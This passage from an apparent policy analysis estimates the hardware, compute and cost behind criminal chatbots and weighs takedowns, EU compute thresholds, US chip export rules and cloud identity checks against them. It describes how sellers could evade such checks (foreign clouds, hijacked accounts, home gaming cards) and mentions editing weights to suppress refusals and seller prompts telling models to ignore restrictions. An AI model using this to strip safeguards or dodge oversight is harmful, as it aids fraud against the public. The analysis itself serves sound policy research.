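Criminal chatbots are also a small part of AI use in crime. Most offenders in the documented cases used mainstream models. Booters, by contrast, were responsible for a large share of the attacks that researchers counted, so closing them could noticeably reduce the total. Suppose criminal chatbots accounted for 10% of AI-assisted fraud, and a takedown made a third of their customers stop for ten weeks. That would prevent about 0.6% of a year's AI-assisted fraud. The 10% is a guess, but if the true share were three times as high, the takedown would still prevent only about 2%.

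Beginners are the most likely to give up rather than switch to another service, and police have tried one cheap way of deterring them from using booters. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Other differences between the two countries may have contributed to this result, but police could run similar advertisements for people who search for WormGPT. The advertisements would probably do little to deter experienced fraudsters.

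Police may learn more from the seized records of AI services than they did from those of booters. After closing the booter Webstresser in 2018, European police used its records to pursue customers as well as operators. A booter's records show whom a customer attacked and when, but a chatbot's logs, if the seller kept them, may also include the customer's own description of what he wants to do and to whom. That could help prove the intent required for an offence such as the one in section 6 of the Fraud Act, and it could let the police warn victims before they lose any money.

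## What compute controls can reach

Police can only close a service after somebody has found it. Controls on compute, the processing power that models need, would act earlier by limiting who can get the hardware. Whether these controls could affect criminal language models depends on how much hardware the trade uses, and simple multiplication gives a fair estimate.

### Running a model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, normally the memory on a graphics card. The space they take up is the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantization often cuts this to 4 bits, or half a byte.

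| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A gaming laptop with an 8 GB graphics chip |
| 24 billion | 48 GB | 12 GB | A gaming card with 16 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One rented 80 GB processor, or an Apple laptop with 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A rented server with eight 80 GB processors |

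The first three sizes match models already in this trade. 10a Labs found that 41% of uncensored models had between three and eight billion parameters, and the model that Venice.ai commissioned has 24 billion. The seller of Luciferus claimed that it has 120 billion. The trillion-parameter size matches Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025.

A model also needs memory for the conversation. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses about 0.13 MB per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens adds roughly 1 GB, which still fits on the laptop. Only the largest open models require an offender to rent a server or buy expensive equipment, and writing a fake invoice hardly requires a model that large.

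### Altering a model and training a new one

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. The model uses two of them, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, perhaps 20,000 short conversations, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³, which is 1.5 million times as many.

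*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a formula for auditing cloud customers that can also be used to convert operations into time. The formula calculates total operations by multiplying a processor's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of processors. Nvidia's H100, a common data centre processor, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $3 an hour.

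| Amount of compute | Operations | Time on one H100 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes | $1 |
| The EU's threshold for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 8 years | $210,000 |
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 19 years | $500,000 |
| Training the model from scratch | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57 years | $1.5 million |
| The EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 790 years | $21 million |

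The rent for computing power leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, which add a lot to the cost of building a new model but little to the cost of altering an existing one. Editing the weights directly to suppress refusals costs even less.

### What the legal thresholds cover

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or certain other content. The stricter rules for systemic risk start at 10²⁵. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the example took more operations than the first threshold but only a fourteenth of the second. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's eight example models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train.

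Someone who alters a model can also become its legal provider, with a provider's duties. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says this depends on whether the alteration significantly changes the model. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the alteration took more than a third of the original training compute. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. The person would have to fine-tune the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many as in the example.

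Freshfields, another law firm, says that a fraudster who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute should use a threshold of one-third of 10²³ FLOP if the model has no systemic risk. Reaching that threshold with this model would still take training on about 700 billion tokens. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission expects few current modifications to pass the one-third threshold. A fraudster who did pass it would be unlikely to submit the required documents.

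Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but to cover the example they would have to regulate anyone who uses one processor for 20 minutes, including students, hospitals and small companies. Someone could also do the same job at home on a good gaming card in a few hours, without any authority knowing.

Proposals for international agreements deliberately leave the same gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first excluding as much as possible of the hardware that can't support a large training run, such as personal computers. This makes sense for detecting large training runs at a manageable cost, but it leaves out the machines on which people alter and run small models.

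### Export controls on chips

American export controls also target large users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since 2009 the government had treated rented computing capacity as outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley.

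Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

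A company that stayed just below the threshold could train the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch in four weeks, but would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. The rule is therefore a real obstacle to training a leading model but hardly hinders work on a small one.

Compute controls could still affect criminals indirectly, because a shortage of compute might delay the next leading Chinese open-weight model. Like a ban on open releases, this delay would give defenders some extra time but wouldn't affect the models already in circulation.

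Compute controls can therefore influence who trains large new base models, but not who alters an existing model or runs one privately. Their influence on new models also weakens as smaller models become as capable as larger ones, since a compute threshold that covers a dangerous model today may miss an equally capable one a year later.

### A seller with thousands of customers

A seller who runs a model for other people needs more hardware than a fraudster at home, which might make the seller easier to notice. Suppose the seller has 5,000 paying customers, which is probably generous given Group-IB's estimate of more than 1,000 users for several vendors together. Suppose also that each customer sends 20 requests a day and gets 500-token answers. An H100 that handles many conversations at once can produce perhaps 2,500 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model.

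| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output per day | 5,000 × 20 × 500 | 50 million tokens |
| Average speed | 50 million ÷ 86,400 seconds | 580 tokens a second |
| Speed at the busiest time | 5 × 580 | 2,900 tokens a second |
| Processors | 2,900 ÷ 2,500, rounded up | 2 |
| Monthly rent | 2 × 720 hours × $3 | $4,320 |

At $30 a month per customer, he would take in $150,000 a month. With a model of 120 billion parameters, each processor would produce about a fifteenth as much text, so he would need 18 processors and pay about $39,000 a month. He would need fewer processors for the many recent large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

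He could also pay another company to run the model. 10a Labs lists an uncensored model on Venice.ai at $0.20 per million input tokens. If each request contained 1,000 tokens and output cost four times as much as input, the monthly bill would be about $1,800.

None of these estimates comes close to a legal threshold. With the small model, the seller would need more than three million customers to use 760 processors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud companies report each customer's total compute twice a year. Two processors running day and night at 40% of their top speed would perform 1.3 × 10²² operations in six months, about an eighth of the EU's lower threshold.

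Usage patterns probably wouldn't expose the seller of a criminal chatbot either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses whether cloud companies could detect misuse, such as customers searching code for flaws, by looking for unusual amounts of computation, but suggests that it probably wouldn't stand out. A chatbot would be even harder to spot, because two processors answering messages all day look like any small company's customer service.

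### Checking who rents the processors

If the amount of compute doesn't reveal the seller, a cloud company could ask every customer for identification. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, would have made American companies that rent out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal grew out of a 2021 executive order on cybercrime and other malicious activity online, so it fits this trade better than the later rules on China do. The identity checks would have applied however much compute a customer rented. A separate reporting requirement would have covered only customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

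The duties would also have applied to foreign companies that resell American providers' services, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

A 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) incorrectly says that the order itself imposed these checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, noted that the companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

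The measures that followed are mainly about China and other foreign adversaries:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let the government restrict foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was waiting for a Senate vote in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).
- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).
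- The November rule expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but only to find companies from the listed countries.

None of these controls is aimed at a seller in London or Lisbon who rents two processors. The Remote Access Security Act could in principle cover him, because it applies to foreigners in general and leaves the details to the Commerce Department, but its sponsors are mainly concerned about Chinese companies.

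General identity checks would at least make a seller show a document to rent a server. The best argument for them is that they would help after a crime, because if investigators traced a product to a rented server, the cloud company could give them a name, much as a cryptocurrency exchange can for a wallet. Some sellers would give up, and careless ones would leave evidence.

A determined seller can get round compute controls in several ways. He can rent from a company abroad. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that checks by American companies alone would miss foreign providers, and urged the government to coordinate with allies. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that industry groups predicted even honest developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks.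 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a customer refused by one company can divide the work among others, and that cloud records don't show privately owned machines. For a service this small, the seller could buy a few gaming cards instead of renting.

The seller could also use somebody else's account. Thieves have long used hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and the same processors can run a language model. An identity check would then lead to the victim. However, two H100s cost $144 a day, which a small company would probably notice on its bill. Each time an owner noticed, the seller would have to move the service while his customers waited. Stolen accounts therefore suit a short attack better than a subscription business. Spending limits and alerts would shorten the theft further without requiring identity checks.

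Customer checks would make more difference for the largest open models, which don't fit on a home computer. An offender who wants to run one for a long break-in may need to rent a server with eight processors, at about $580 a day. Fewer companies rent out such servers, so they could check those customers without asking everyone who hosts a website for documents.

### The cost to lawful customers

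*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, argued that the 2024 plan would be ineffective and would create new privacy risks for customers. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, also objected on behalf of users who value the security of their personal and business information. Its members had a financial interest in opposing the checks because they would have had to pay for them, but the privacy risk is real. Stored identity documents are valuable to thieves, and the fake verification pages described earlier show that criminals already know how to exploit such checks.

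*Closing the Remote Access Loop* replies that a cloud company can verify customers, as banks do, without looking at what they store or run. This addresses the fear of surveillance better than the fear of theft. But a check that ignores what customers run can't distinguish a criminal chatbot from a lawful one. If one in 10,000 customers ran a criminal service, 9,999 honest customers would have to hand over their documents for every offender, and the offender might present false ones.

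Companies that run open models for customers can intervene more precisely because they can process the requests themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes automated monitoring that would keep logs only when a highly accurate filter detected particular kinds of misuse. Such a filter would struggle to recognize a single fake invoice, but it would have a better chance of detecting the seller's standing instructions. These accompany every customer's request and, in the products whose instructions have leaked, openly tell the model to ignore its restrictions.
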